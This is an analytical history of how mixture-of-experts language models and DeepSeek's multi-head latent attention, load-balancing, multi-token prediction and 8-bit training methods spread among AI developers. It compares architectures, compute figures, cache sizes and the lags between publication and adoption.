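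In January 2021 Fedus and colleagues simplified the router by sending each token to just one expert, and found that quality did not fall. Earlier researchers had assumed that a router must compare at least two experts to learn. The largest model, Switch-C, had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts. With the same computing resources, it reached a given accuracy in predicting missing words four times as fast as T5-XXL, a dense Google model.

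*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applied the mixture-of-experts design to the same kind of model as GPT-3, one that continues a text and learns a task from examples in its input. The model had 1.2 trillion parameters and used 96.6 billion of them for each token. Its average score across 29 language tasks was higher than GPT-3's, whether the prompt contained no examples, one or several.

Training compute depends on active rather than total parameters, so the trillion-parameter headlines are a poor guide to the size of these experiments. The table includes a model that Meta's researchers published in the same month as GLaM. The compute figures are rough. GShard's assumes the processors ran at peak speed throughout, which they cannot have done, and Switch-C's assumes a trillion training tokens.

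| Model | Developer | Published | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard | Google | Jun 2020 | 600 | 1.5 | under 0.5 × 10²³ |
| Switch-C | Google | Jan 2021 | 1,571 | 1.5 | about 0.1 × 10²³ |
| GLaM | Google | Dec 2021 | 1,200 | 96.6 | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| Meta's largest MoE | Meta | Dec 2021 | 1,100 | about 9 | 0.2 × 10²³ |

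Only GLaM used as much compute as GPT-3, so Google's first demonstration at scale came in December 2021 and not in June 2020.

### Why few outsiders used the design

Secrecy does not explain the delay, since Google released the code and all the trained weights of the Switch models. Hugging Face's copy of the largest one dates from November 2022 (*switch-c-2048*, 2022). Meta released MoE language models with 15 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters for research use, and in 2022 it released an MoE translation model, NLLB-MoE. Some developers built their own. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, in June 2021, five months after the Switch paper. But in December 2021, Du and colleagues wrote that such models were "not yet common" in language research.

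One difficulty was that training could be unstable. The router makes a hard choice between experts, so a small rounding error can change which ones it picks. When Fedus and colleagues trained a 32-expert model entirely in 16-bit bfloat16, it diverged. Doing the router's own calculations in 32 bits fixed that with almost no loss of speed. The fix was not enough for Switch-XXL, which had fewer parameters than Switch-C but did about seven times as much computation per sequence. It was sometimes unstable, and the researchers stopped its training early. Du and colleagues had to go back to an earlier saved copy of GLaM when training went wrong. Such instability was a serious deterrent for a company that could afford only one large run.

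Memory was another obstacle. Switch-C does about as much work per token as a dense model of 1.5 billion parameters, which fits on a laptop, but its weights take up 3.1 terabytes and would fill forty 80 GB processors. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Switch Transformers C*, Google had trained the model only to fill in missing words, so users still had to train it for a task. Meta's translation model was smaller, but Hugging Face warned that running it with Meta's original software took about 600 GB of memory, half for loading the weights and half for building the model to put them in.

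The software was weak because it had been built for dense models. An MoE layer must send each token to the processor that holds its expert and then return the result, and the number of tokens per expert changes with every batch. Lepikhin and colleagues found that the common programming frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, lacked efficient support for dividing up such a model, so they extended Google's own compiler. Fedus and colleagues designed their version for TPUs, which require the size of every calculation to be set in advance, so they capped the number of tokens per expert. Most developers outside Google used Nvidia processors. MegaBlocks, a free program that runs MoE layers efficiently on those processors and handles uneven numbers of tokens, appeared only in November 2022.

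Outsiders also had reason to doubt that the benefit was real. Switch-XXL predicted text better than T5-XXL, a dense model, but after further training it scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while T5-XXL scored 89.3. Fedus and colleagues had initially trained Switch-XXL on only about half as much text as T5-XXL, so the comparison is weak evidence of which design is better. They also reported anomalies they could not explain. For example, Switch-C predicted text about as well as Switch-XXL but did worse at answering questions about a passage.

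GLaM's comparison with GPT-3 had a different weakness. Du and colleagues reported that training took 456 megawatt-hours of electricity, against 1,287 for GPT-3. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) repeats this 2.8-fold saving and notes that GLaM trained on the newer TPU v4. The design can't have directly caused the saving. GLaM did half as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3 but trained on about twice as many tokens, 600 billion, so the two runs needed nearly the same number of operations. Most of the difference must come from the processors and how well Google used them. The design probably did help GLaM get better scores from the same amount of arithmetic, though GLaM also had better-filtered text. Google ran a fairer test by training dense models on the same text as GLaM, but it did not release their weights.

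When Meta's researchers ran a similar comparison, their MoE models matched dense ones with about a quarter of the compute at modest compute budgets, but the advantage shrank as the budget grew. A developer planning a run ten or a hundred times larger could reasonably wonder whether any advantage would remain. Dense models also kept improving as they grew, which, as Fedus and colleagues observed, removed much of the reason to try anything else.

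### GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5

OpenAI may have chosen a mixture-of-experts design as early as 2022. In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4, whose design OpenAI had kept secret, was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. The following month the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that it had sixteen experts of about 111 billion parameters, two of them used for each token, with about 1.8 trillion parameters in total and 280 billion active. The firm also reported that GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, that would have taken 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 60 times GLaM's training compute.

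The two accounts agree on the total but disagree about the experts. Both may come from the same people inside the industry, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. OpenAI confirmed neither. In December 2023, The Decoder's *Mixtral 8x7B is currently the best open source LLM, says Mistral* still described the design of GPT-4 as a rumour. NVIDIA's *Applying Mixture of Experts in LLM Architectures* lists GPT-4 as an MoE as if this were established. NVIDIA sells processors to OpenAI and may well know, but its blog post could also just be repeating press reports.

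If the reports are right, the design spread fast, and OpenAI was the first company outside Google to use an MoE in a frontier model. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, eight months after the GLaM paper. The reports may also have influenced other developers by giving them a reason to think that the design worked at the largest scale. xAI and Mistral were both new companies planning their first large models at the time, but there is no direct evidence that the reports influenced either.

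Google itself did not switch to MoE models quickly. PaLM, its largest model of 2022, came out four months after GLaM and was dense. In February 2024, 44 months after the GShard paper, Google disclosed that Gemini 1.5 Pro was a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. It said the model performed about as well as Gemini 1.0 Ultra with less training compute, but did not give the number of experts or parameters. Google may have used the design in earlier products without saying so, but PaLM at least shows that the people who knew most about MoE models did not always think they were the better choice.

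### Mixtral's release

Mistral posted a download link for Mixtral without explanation on 8 December 2023 and published *Mixtral of experts* (2023) three days later. The architecture was close to GShard's, but Jiang and colleagues note that Mixtral has experts in every layer rather than every other one and uses a simpler rule for the second expert. Mistral added a strong model of a practical size, under a licence that allowed commercial use. Mixtral's total parameters are only 3.6 times its active ones, compared with 12 times for GLaM and about a thousand times for Switch-C, so a small company can afford the memory it needs. Mistral also contributed code to vLLM, a popular free program for running language models, so that it could run Mixtral using MegaBlocks. Lambert recalled that people scrambled to find ways to test the model in the few days before this code was available.

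Jiang and colleagues ran Mixtral and Meta's models through the same tests. A selection of the results:

| Test | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.5% | 70.6% | 69.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.2% | 40.2% | 29.3% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 28.4% | 13.8% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 81.0% | 84.4% | 85.4% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 74.2% | 77.2% | 80.4% |

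Mixtral was clearly better at programming and mathematics, level on MMLU and slightly worse on two tests of common sense. On the independent LMSYS leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the chat version of Mixtral was rated 1121 that December, compared with 1117 for OpenAI's best GPT-3.5 model, 1077 for Llama 2 70B and 1243 for GPT-4 Turbo.

None of this shows how much the experts contributed. Mistral's dense 7-billion-parameter model already beat Meta's Llama 2 13B on MMLU by seven points, so Mistral was probably better at choosing data or training on it. A proper test would have compared Mixtral with a dense 13-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on the same text, but Mistral published no such model. The Allen Institute for AI made that kind of comparison in September 2024 for *OLMoE*, a small MoE with about one billion active parameters. The MoE matched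 a dense model with the same number of active parameters after training on about a third as many tokens, but it processed fewer tokens per second, so it reached that point only about twice as fast.

### The open models that followed

At least six other developers released the weights of an MoE model within five months of Mixtral. Some of these projects were too far along to have been responses to Mixtral, since a large model takes months to plan and train. The table leaves out the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published a version with many small experts in January 2024. Where Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI released several sizes, the table lists the largest.

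| Model | Developer | Weights released | Total / active parameters (billions) | Did training begin before Mixtral's release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | xAI | 17 Mar 2024 | 314 / about 80 | Yes; pre-training ended in October 2023 |
| DBRX | Databricks | 27 Mar 2024 | 132 / 36 | Unclear; the main work took three months, after earlier experiments |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Alibaba | 28 Mar 2024 | 14.3 / 2.7 | Not disclosed |
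| Jamba | AI21 Labs | 28 Mar 2024 | 52 / 12 | Not disclosed |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Mistral AI | 10 Apr 2024 | 141 / 39 | Not disclosed |
| Arctic | Snowflake | 24 Apr 2024 | 480 / 17 | Probably not; training took under three months |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 5 Apr 2025 | 400 / 17 | Almost certainly not; its training text runs to August 2024 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 28 Apr 2025 | 235 / 22 | Almost certainly not; Alibaba used its Qwen2.5 models to prepare the text |
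| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 5 Aug 2025 | 117 / 5.1 | Almost certainly not; its training text runs to June 2024 |

xAI developed Grok-1 in parallel with Mixtral. Both models have eight experts and use two per token. Grok-1 was released later, but xAI had finished the main part of Grok-1's training two months before Mistral posted the link to Mixtral. Both companies could have taken the arrangement from Google's papers. Mixtral 8x22B doesn't count as adoption either, because it also came from Mistral.

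The teams behind DBRX and Arctic already knew the design well and probably learned little from Mixtral, though it may have persuaded their managers to go ahead. Databricks trained DBRX with MegaBlocks, and one of the company's founders, Matei Zaharia, co-wrote the MegaBlocks paper. If the three months of main work on DBRX ended with its release, that work began around the end of December 2023, only weeks after Mixtral came out, and the experiments behind it began earlier. Several members of Snowflake's Arctic team had earlier worked at Microsoft on DeepSpeed-MoE, a system for training and running such models that Microsoft described in 2022. Both models also differ from Mixtral in how they use experts. DBRX has sixteen experts and uses four, while Arctic has 128 and combines two of them with a dense network that processes every token.

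Qwen1.5-MoE is more likely to have been directly influenced by Mixtral, since Alibaba's announcement credited Mixtral with the surge of interest in the design. It is also a small model, and Alibaba saved time by starting from the trained weights of a dense model. Jamba is hard to place because its main novelty is that AI21 Labs replaced most of its attention layers with Mamba, a method that condenses earlier text into a state of fixed size.

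After this burst, MoE models spread more slowly until 2025. *Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers* charts when developers' MoE models were added to Hugging Face's widely used software library, and places the turning point at DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* also dates the marked rise in their popularity to that year. With gpt-oss, OpenAI confirmed for the first time that it had built an MoE language model, but this does not show whether GPT-4, which it had trained three years earlier, was also one.

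### Meta's refusal and reversal

Meta was the most conspicuous holdout. When Lambert wrote about Mixtral in December 2023, he wondered whether Llama 3 would be an MoE, but it was dense. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, another dense model, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its researchers said they chose a standard dense transformer over a mixture of experts to make training as stable as possible.

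Meta chose a dense design for Llama 3.1 even though it had trained an MoE with 1.1 trillion parameters by 2021. FAIR, its research laboratory, reported in that model's card that MoEs predict text much better than dense models for a given compute budget. But the earlier model had needed less than a thousandth of the compute that Meta was about to use for Llama 3.1. Meta was committing more than 16,000 processors to a single run for weeks, and it had had to restart the training of OPT-175B many times. Using more compute per token to lower the risk of failure was a defensible choice.

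However, the dense Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 billion operations per token. Llama 4 Maverick, an MoE that Meta released less than nine months later, needs about 34 billion, 24 times fewer. When Meta announced Llama 4, it said that an MoE gives better quality than a dense model for a fixed training budget, as its own laboratory had reported in 2021.

There is only weak evidence that DeepSeek-V3, a very strong and cheap MoE from December 2024, prompted Meta's switch to MoE, though it is the obvious explanation. Raschka finds Maverick's overall architecture very similar to DeepSeek's, but the differences he lists are where copying would be most likely to show. Maverick uses grouped-query attention instead of DeepSeek's compressed cache, runs two large experts per token instead of nine small ones, and alternates MoE layers with dense ones, as GShard and GLaM had done years earlier. Maverick's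 training text ends in August 2024, so Meta may well have settled on an MoE before DeepSeek-V3 existed. DeepSeek's success could still have made Meta more confident in that decision.

### The lag from Google and the lag from Mistral

The table gives the delay in months from each of Google's papers and from Mixtral.

| Clock starts at | GPT-4 (Mar 2023), if it was an MoE | Mixtral (Dec 2023) | DBRX (Mar 2024) | Llama 4 (Apr 2025) |
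|---|---|---|---|---|
| GShard (Jun 2020) | 33 | 42 | 45 | 58 |
| Switch (Jan 2021) | 26 | 35 | 38 | 51 |
| GLaM (Dec 2021) | 15 | 24 | 27 | 40 |
| Mixtral (Dec 2023) | – | – | 3 | 16 |

Adoption lag is best counted from GLaM, the first demonstration at scale. That gives 24 months to Mixtral, or 23 to Grok-1, which xAI first offered to users as a chatbot in November 2023. The lag covers everything that had to happen before outsiders found the design worth using: better software, processors with more memory, and enough confidence to commit a large training run to it. It does not measure a lead for Google, which had published the design and then built PaLM without it. If the unconfirmed reports about GPT-4 are correct, the lag was only 15 months, though most outsiders could not have known that at the time.

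The time since Mixtral's release measures how soon other developers released an MoE once they had a good working example to inspect. Three or four months is fast, but much of that speed came from projects already under way and engineers who had worked on the design for years. Meta's 16 months are closer to a true response time, although Meta chose to spend part of that period building something else.

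Once a company decided to build a mixture-of-experts model, it probably needed well under a year. xAI, incorporated in March 2023, had trained a model with 314 billion parameters by October. It had hired people from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, but any serious rival would also have had experienced staff. This suggests that most of the two years between GLaM and Mixtral passed before outsiders were ready to commit to the design, and that building it took only a few months.

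## DeepSeek's attention and training methods, 2024 to 2026

The Chinese company DeepSeek released two large mixture-of-experts models in 2024, DeepSeek-V2 in May and DeepSeek-V3 in December. Both use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek designed to shrink the KV cache, and V3 also introduced several training methods. DeepSeek published a detailed paper and the weights for each model, so rivals could start copying immediately, but no other developer released a very large open-weight model with MLA until July 2025, 14 months after V2 and seven after V3.

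### How multi-head latent attention shrinks the cache

Ainslie and colleagues at Google Research introduced grouped-query attention in *GQA* (2023). If all the heads form a single group, it becomes multi-query attention, which needs the least memory but loses some quality. *Sparse Query Attention (SQA)* (2025) explains that GQA became a standard choice because it is nearly as fast as multi-query attention and nearly as good as ordinary attention, in which the heads share nothing.

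MLA gives every head its own key and value but does not store them. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a layer multiplies the token's vector h, which has 7,168 numbers, by a learned matrix D to get a much shorter vector c, which has 512. The cache stores c. For each of the layer's 128 heads, two more learned matrices, Uᵢ and Wᵢ, turn c into a key and a value of 128 numbers each:

c = D h,  kᵢ = Uᵢ c,  vᵢ = Wᵢ c

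Training adjusts all these matrices together, so the model learns which information to keep in the 512 numbers.

Rebuilding 128 keys for every earlier token would be slow, but the model can avoid it while it writes. An earlier token's score is the dot product of the query qᵢ with that token's key, and

qᵢ · (Uᵢ c) = (Uᵢᵀ qᵢ) · c

The model therefore transforms each query once and compares it directly with the stored vectors. It handles values similarly, adding up the weighted vectors and then applying Wᵢ.

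RoPE, which V3 uses to mark each token's position, complicates this because it rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on where the token is in the text. If the model rotated the rebuilt keys, a different rotation would come between qᵢ and Uᵢ for every earlier token, and the model could no longer transform the query only once. DeepSeek therefore put the position into a separate key of 64 numbers, which the layer computes directly from h and all the heads share. The cache stores this key alongside c.

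With V3's dimensions and two bytes per number, the alternatives compare as follows.

| Attention | Numbers stored per token and layer | Bytes per token and layer | Cache for 128,000 tokens in 61 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 128 heads | 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 | 65,536 | 512 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 | 4,096 | 32 GB |
| Multi-query, 1 group | 2 × 1 × 128 = 256 | 512 | 4 GB |
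| MLA | 512 + 64 = 576 | 1,152 | 9 GB |

MLA's cache is 57 times smaller than that of ordinary attention, a ratio that *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) also gives. But few large models still used ordinary attention by 2024, and MLA's cache is 3.6 times smaller than that of eight-group GQA. DeepSeek's engineers chose a more flattering comparison, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts V3's cache at 70 kilobytes per token and Llama's at 516, a factor of 7.3. Llama has 126 layers and V3 has 61, which accounts for a factor of about two.

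MLA saves memory but requires more arithmetic. When generating text, V3 compares 576 numbers per head with each earlier token, while a model with GQA typically compares 128. This matters little if the processor would otherwise be waiting for memory. Arithmetic is the tighter limit during training and prompt processing, so DeepSeek rebuilds the full keys and values for those tasks, as the appendix to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes. With MLA, the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text, as Singh notes.

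### The evidence on quality

In the V2 paper, DeepSeek claimed a 93.3 per cent smaller cache, 42.5 per cent lower training costs and a maximum generation speed 5.76 times as high as those of DeepSeek 67B, its earlier dense model. MLA accounts for only part of the cache reduction. DeepSeek 67B has 95 layers with eight key-value groups and stores 194,560 numbers per token, while V2 has 60 layers and stores 34,560, which is 82 per cent fewer. DeepSeek got the rest of the reduction by storing each number in about six bits instead of 16. The lower training cost comes mainly from the mixture of experts, because V2 uses only 21 billion parameters per token.

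The paper also reported ablations, experiments that change one part of a model and keep the rest the same. Dense models with about 7 billion parameters scored 45.2 on the MMLU exam with ordinary attention and 41.2 with GQA. Mixture-of-experts models with about 250 billion parameters scored 59.0 with MLA and 57.5 with ordinary attention. Raschka finds this a much stronger reason to use MLA than the memory it saves. But these were separate experiments on different kinds of model, so they did not compare MLA with GQA directly.

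Zhipu AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, ran the direct test and reported it in *GLM-5* (2026). Zhipu used Muon, a newer optimiser than the one DeepSeek had used. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights.

| Design | RACE (reading) | BBH (hard reasoning) | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, 8 groups | 79.6 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 38.5 |
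| MLA | 77.8 | 48.9 | 46.2 | 33.5 |
| MLA, modified Muon | 79.9 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 36.7 |
| MLA, modified Muon, fewer and larger heads | 79.6 | 51.3 | 47.5 | 36.6 |

In Zhipu's tests, MLA was clearly worse than GQA at first. Zhipu's optimiser, Muon, had been treating the matrices of all the attention heads as one block, so the company's engineers split them to let each head learn at its own rate. They concluded that MLA then matched GQA, though it still trailed by one and a half to two points on BBH and HumanEval. DeepSeek-V2's result therefore did not carry over automatically to a developer with a different optimiser.

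### Small experts and load balancing

V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Most of its layers have 256 experts, each a quarter of the size of Mixtral's, and run eight of them per token along with a shared expert that processes every token. DeepSeek had introduced this arrangement, DeepSeekMoE, in January 2024. Choosing eight experts out of 256 allows about 400 trillion combinations, compared with 28 for Mixtral's two out of eight, so V3 can fit its computation much more closely to each token. The shared expert can learn what is useful for all tokens, so the others don't each have to learn it.

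DeepSeek's 256 experts are difficult to run because they have to be spread across many machines. DeepSeek found that sending tokens between machines took about as long as the computation itself. It limited each token to four machines and wrote software that sends one group of tokens while the processors work on another. A rival could learn about the design quickly, but it needed engineers who could write that kind of software.

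V3 gives each expert a bias instead of using the usual penalty for uneven use. The router adds this number to the expert's score when it picks the top eight. After each training step, the bias falls by 0.001 for every overloaded expert and rises by 0.001 for every underloaded one. If an overloaded expert scores 0.60 for a token, an underloaded one scores 0.58, and there is room for only one, the gap closes by 0.002 per step and the router picks the underloaded expert after 11 steps. The bias affects only this choice, and the weight of an expert's output still depends on its original score.

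DeepSeek calls this balancing without an auxiliary loss, although V3 keeps a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. In an ablation with 229-billion-parameter models, the bias method raised the GSM8K score from 70.7 to 74.5 and HumanEval from 40.2 to 46.3, while MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.2. The gain seems to come from letting a text about mathematics, for example, use some experts far more than others. In DeepSeek's tests on small models, a penalty calculated over a whole batch of texts did exactly as well as the bias, and both beat a penalty calculated for each text. A rival could therefore have had the same benefit by calculating its penalty over whole batches, without copying the bias.

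### Multi-token prediction and 8-bit training

DeepSeek trained V3 on the usual task of predicting the next token, but added a module that predicts the token after that. The module combines the main model's vector for a position with the vector for the next token, then passes the result through one more transformer layer to make its prediction. DeepSeek added the module's errors to the training loss, with a weight of 0.3 at first and 0.1 later. After training, a user can discard the module or use it to generate text faster by having it draft a token that the main model then checks.

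Multi-token prediction came from a 2024 paper by researchers at Meta, so DeepSeek was an adopter in this case. In DeepSeek's ablation with a 229-billion-parameter model, adding it raised the HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain is about 15 problems. Most other benchmark scores changed by less than two points, and MMLU fell slightly.

DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed, but an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Software usually multiplies a whole matrix by one scaling factor to fit its entries into the 8-bit range, so a single very large entry can push the rest towards zero. V3 uses a separate factor for each group of 128 numbers in a token's vector and each 128 × 128 block of weights, so a very large entry affects only its own group or block.

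A second problem was that Nvidia's H800 processor kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products. DeepSeek measured errors of almost 2 per cent in sums of 4,096 terms. Its software therefore moves the running total to more precise 32-bit registers after every 128 terms. The router, the attention calculation and a few other sensitive parts stay at higher precision. In two test runs of about a trillion tokens each, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of a 16-bit run's.

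### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million processor hours. The main training took 2.664 million of these, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and the final stage, which turns it into an assistant, took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. The main training took less than two months on 2,048 H800 processors.

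The GPU hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated 2.5 million by applying general formulas to the model's size and training text. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 still beat the Llama model on most benchmarks, including MMLU, where it scored 87.1 against 84.4.

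The $5.6 million is the rental price of one training run, not the full cost of developing V3. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and all experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the company's own cluster. The final stage of training used answers from an early version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, whose training was a separate expense. Cottier estimated that the total compute for GPT-3 and OPT-175B cost about four times as much as their final training runs. At that ratio, V3's total compute would have cost a little over $20 million. A rival that copied the finished design could skip many of the experiments, so its compute bill may be closer to $5.6 million than DeepSeek's was.

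### Who adopted MLA, and when

The table lists some of the developers that adopted MLA. It counts months from calendar month to calendar month.

| Model | Developer | Released | Total parameters (billions) | Months after V2 | Months after V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | ModelBest, Tsinghua University | Sep 2024 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Moonlight | Moonshot AI | Feb 2025 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | Jul 2025 | 1,040 | 14 | 7 |
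| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | Dec 2025 | 675 | 19 | 12 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | Feb 2026 | 744 | 21 | 14 |
| Ling 2.5 | Ant Group | Feb 2026 | 1,000 | 21 | 14 |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | Mar 2026 | 105 | 22 | 15 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | Aug 2026 | 688 | 27 | 20 |

Small trials came quickly because small models take little time or money to train. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that Moonlight has 3 billion active parameters and was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, which implies about 10²³ FLOP, or 3 per cent of V3's compute. For very large models, the lag after V3 was seven to 20 months. Huawei was a little faster than the table shows, because it described a 718-billion-parameter model with MLA in May 2025 but released the weights later. SK Telecom may also have adopted the design earlier, since A.X K2 is an enlarged version of a previous model.

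The date from which to measure rivals' response is debatable. Neither V2 nor V3 used nearly as much compute as the largest training runs of its time, so strictly speaking neither showed that the design worked at scale. V3 is still the better starting point because its scores, unlike V2's, were comparable to those of the leading closed models of 2024, and a design used in a model of that quality was much less risky to adopt.

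Most adopters closely copied DeepSeek's attention design, multi-head latent attention (MLA). SemiAnalysis lists sizes of 512 and 64 for Moonshot's later Kimi K2.7-Code, the same as in DeepSeek's V3. *LongStraw* (2026) also reports a 512-number vector for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. By mid-2026, some developers were using MLA in fewer layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that July, has MLA in only 24 of its 93 layers.

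### What Kimi K2 kept and changed

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with almost the same compute as V3. Its report, *Kimi K2* (2025), compares the two designs.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts used per token | 8, plus 1 shared | 8, plus 1 shared |
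| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 |
| Router limits each token to certain groups of experts | Yes | No |

Moonshot tested many alternatives before adopting V3's architecture for K2, according to Shaowei Liu, an engineer who worked on K2's infrastructure. None did better than V3's, though some tied. Moonshot was already taking two risks, with the Muon optimiser and a larger model, and did not want to add an unproven architecture. It kept V3's structure and changed only its numerical settings, while requiring that K2 cost no more to run than V3.

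Moonshot chose 384 experts because small-scale experiments showed that a larger pool lowered the loss even when each token used the same number of experts. It offset the extra memory traffic by halving the number of attention heads. Using 128 heads instead of 64 would have required 83 per cent more computation on a text of 128,000 tokens, and in Moonshot's tests doubling the heads improved the loss by only 0.5 to 1.2 per cent. Liu estimates that the extra experts added about 2.5 gigabytes of weights for each processor to read, while halving the heads saved 5 gigabytes. SK Telecom later copied this change too, and its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) cites Moonshot's findings.

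Making MLA and Muon work together was harder. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, the scores that go into softmax soon exceeded 1,000, which can make training diverge. The usual remedy is to normalise each query and key, but MLA doesn't compute the full keys when the model generates text. Moonshot's engineers instead checked each head's largest score after every training step. If it exceeded 100, they shrank that head's query and key matrices just enough to bring it back to 100. They left the shared position key alone because changing it would have affected every head. K2 then trained without any sudden jumps in the loss.

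Seven months was enough to test alternatives, develop a new way to stabilise the optimiser and complete a training run about as large as V3's. A developer that retrained V3 unchanged could probably have finished sooner, but it would have gained little because it could already download V3.

### Why others kept grouped-query attention

Several strong developers did not adopt MLA. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (jianyuh) lists Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and MiniMax-M2 as users of GQA in 2025. Llama 4 and Qwen3 came out only four months after V3, too soon to count as rejections of MLA. MiniMax is a clearer case, because it released M2.5 with plain GQA in February 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*).

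Few of these companies have explained their choice, so the reasons are mostly inference. GQA is simpler to build and serve, and the common software already supported it. It had also spread much faster than MLA. Meta used it in Llama 2 in July 2023, two months after Ainslie and colleagues at Google published the method. They had shown how to convert an existing model by averaging the keys and values of several heads and then training a little longer, so developers could try GQA with little extra training.

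Hardware probably mattered too. Companies often divide a model's heads among eight processors. With eight groups, each processor stores one group's keys and values, or 256 numbers per token and layer. MLA has only one compressed vector, which every head needs, so with this split each processor has to store all 576 numbers. MLA then uses more than twice as much memory on each processor, even though it saves memory overall. DeepSeek avoids this largely by giving different users' texts to different processors, which suits a company with many users.

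Zhipu's engineers also wrote that DeepSeek had chosen V3's number of attention heads to suit the H800, and that this number was unsuitable for other processors. GLM-5 had to run on seven kinds of Chinese chip as well. The engineers cut the number of heads by a third and made each one larger, which kept the training computation the same and reduced the computation needed to generate text.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 shrinks the cache another way, by replacing three-quarters of its attention layers with a method that has no growing cache. All else being equal, that cuts the cache to a quarter of its size, a slightly larger saving than MLA offers over eight-group GQA. Alibaba therefore had less reason to switch to MLA, and its use of GQA does not show that it was behind.

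### How the training methods spread

Developers adopted DeepSeek's training methods and its attention design separately. Zhipu's GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, seven months after V3, used the bias method of load balancing and a multi-token prediction layer. Zhipu did not adopt MLA in its largest models until GLM-5, another seven months later. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, also has multi-token prediction without MLA, as do GLM-4.7 and MiniMax M2.1, which both predict three extra tokens where V3 predicts one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, by contrast, uses MLA and follows V3's architecture closely, but Raschka notes that it has no multi-token prediction.

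Multi-token prediction is easy to adopt because it adds a module and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. It is also easy to improve. DeepSeek trained V3's module to predict one extra token and could run it repeatedly to draft more, but the later tokens were less reliable. Zhipu trained GLM-5 with three prediction steps that share parameters. In Zhipu's own test, the main model accepted an average of 2.76 tokens at a time, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

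It is harder to establish who adopted 8-bit training from whom. DeepSeek wrote that V3 was the first to prove the method in an extremely large model, but Inflection AI had said in November 2023 that it used 8-bit numbers and about 10²⁵ FLOP to train Inflection-2. Meta said in April 2025 that it was training its largest Llama 4 model in 8 bits. That was only four months after V3, so Meta had probably started independently. DeepSeek added a published recipe. Moonshot took only part of it, storing some of K2's intermediate values in 8 bits but avoiding 8-bit arithmetic because early tests had suggested a loss of quality.

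Newer hardware has since made the method easier to use. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation after the H800, can apply a separate scaling factor to each small group of numbers, which DeepSeek had to do in software. Nvidia had announced this feature before V3 appeared, so DeepSeek did not prompt it. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports pre-training tests with a number format that uses this kind of scaling, as a routine check on its main results.

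### What prompted developers to adopt MLA

Few developers adopted MLA in response to the V2 paper alone, though it described the method completely and the weights were available. MiniCPM3 is the only adopter in the table from the seven months before V3. V3 followed on 26 December 2024, and R1, which is built on V3, on 20 January 2025. R1 drew worldwide press coverage and briefly cut Nvidia's market value by hundreds of billions of dollars. In February, nine months after V2 but only weeks after R1, two research groups published methods for converting existing models to MLA. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites both methods.

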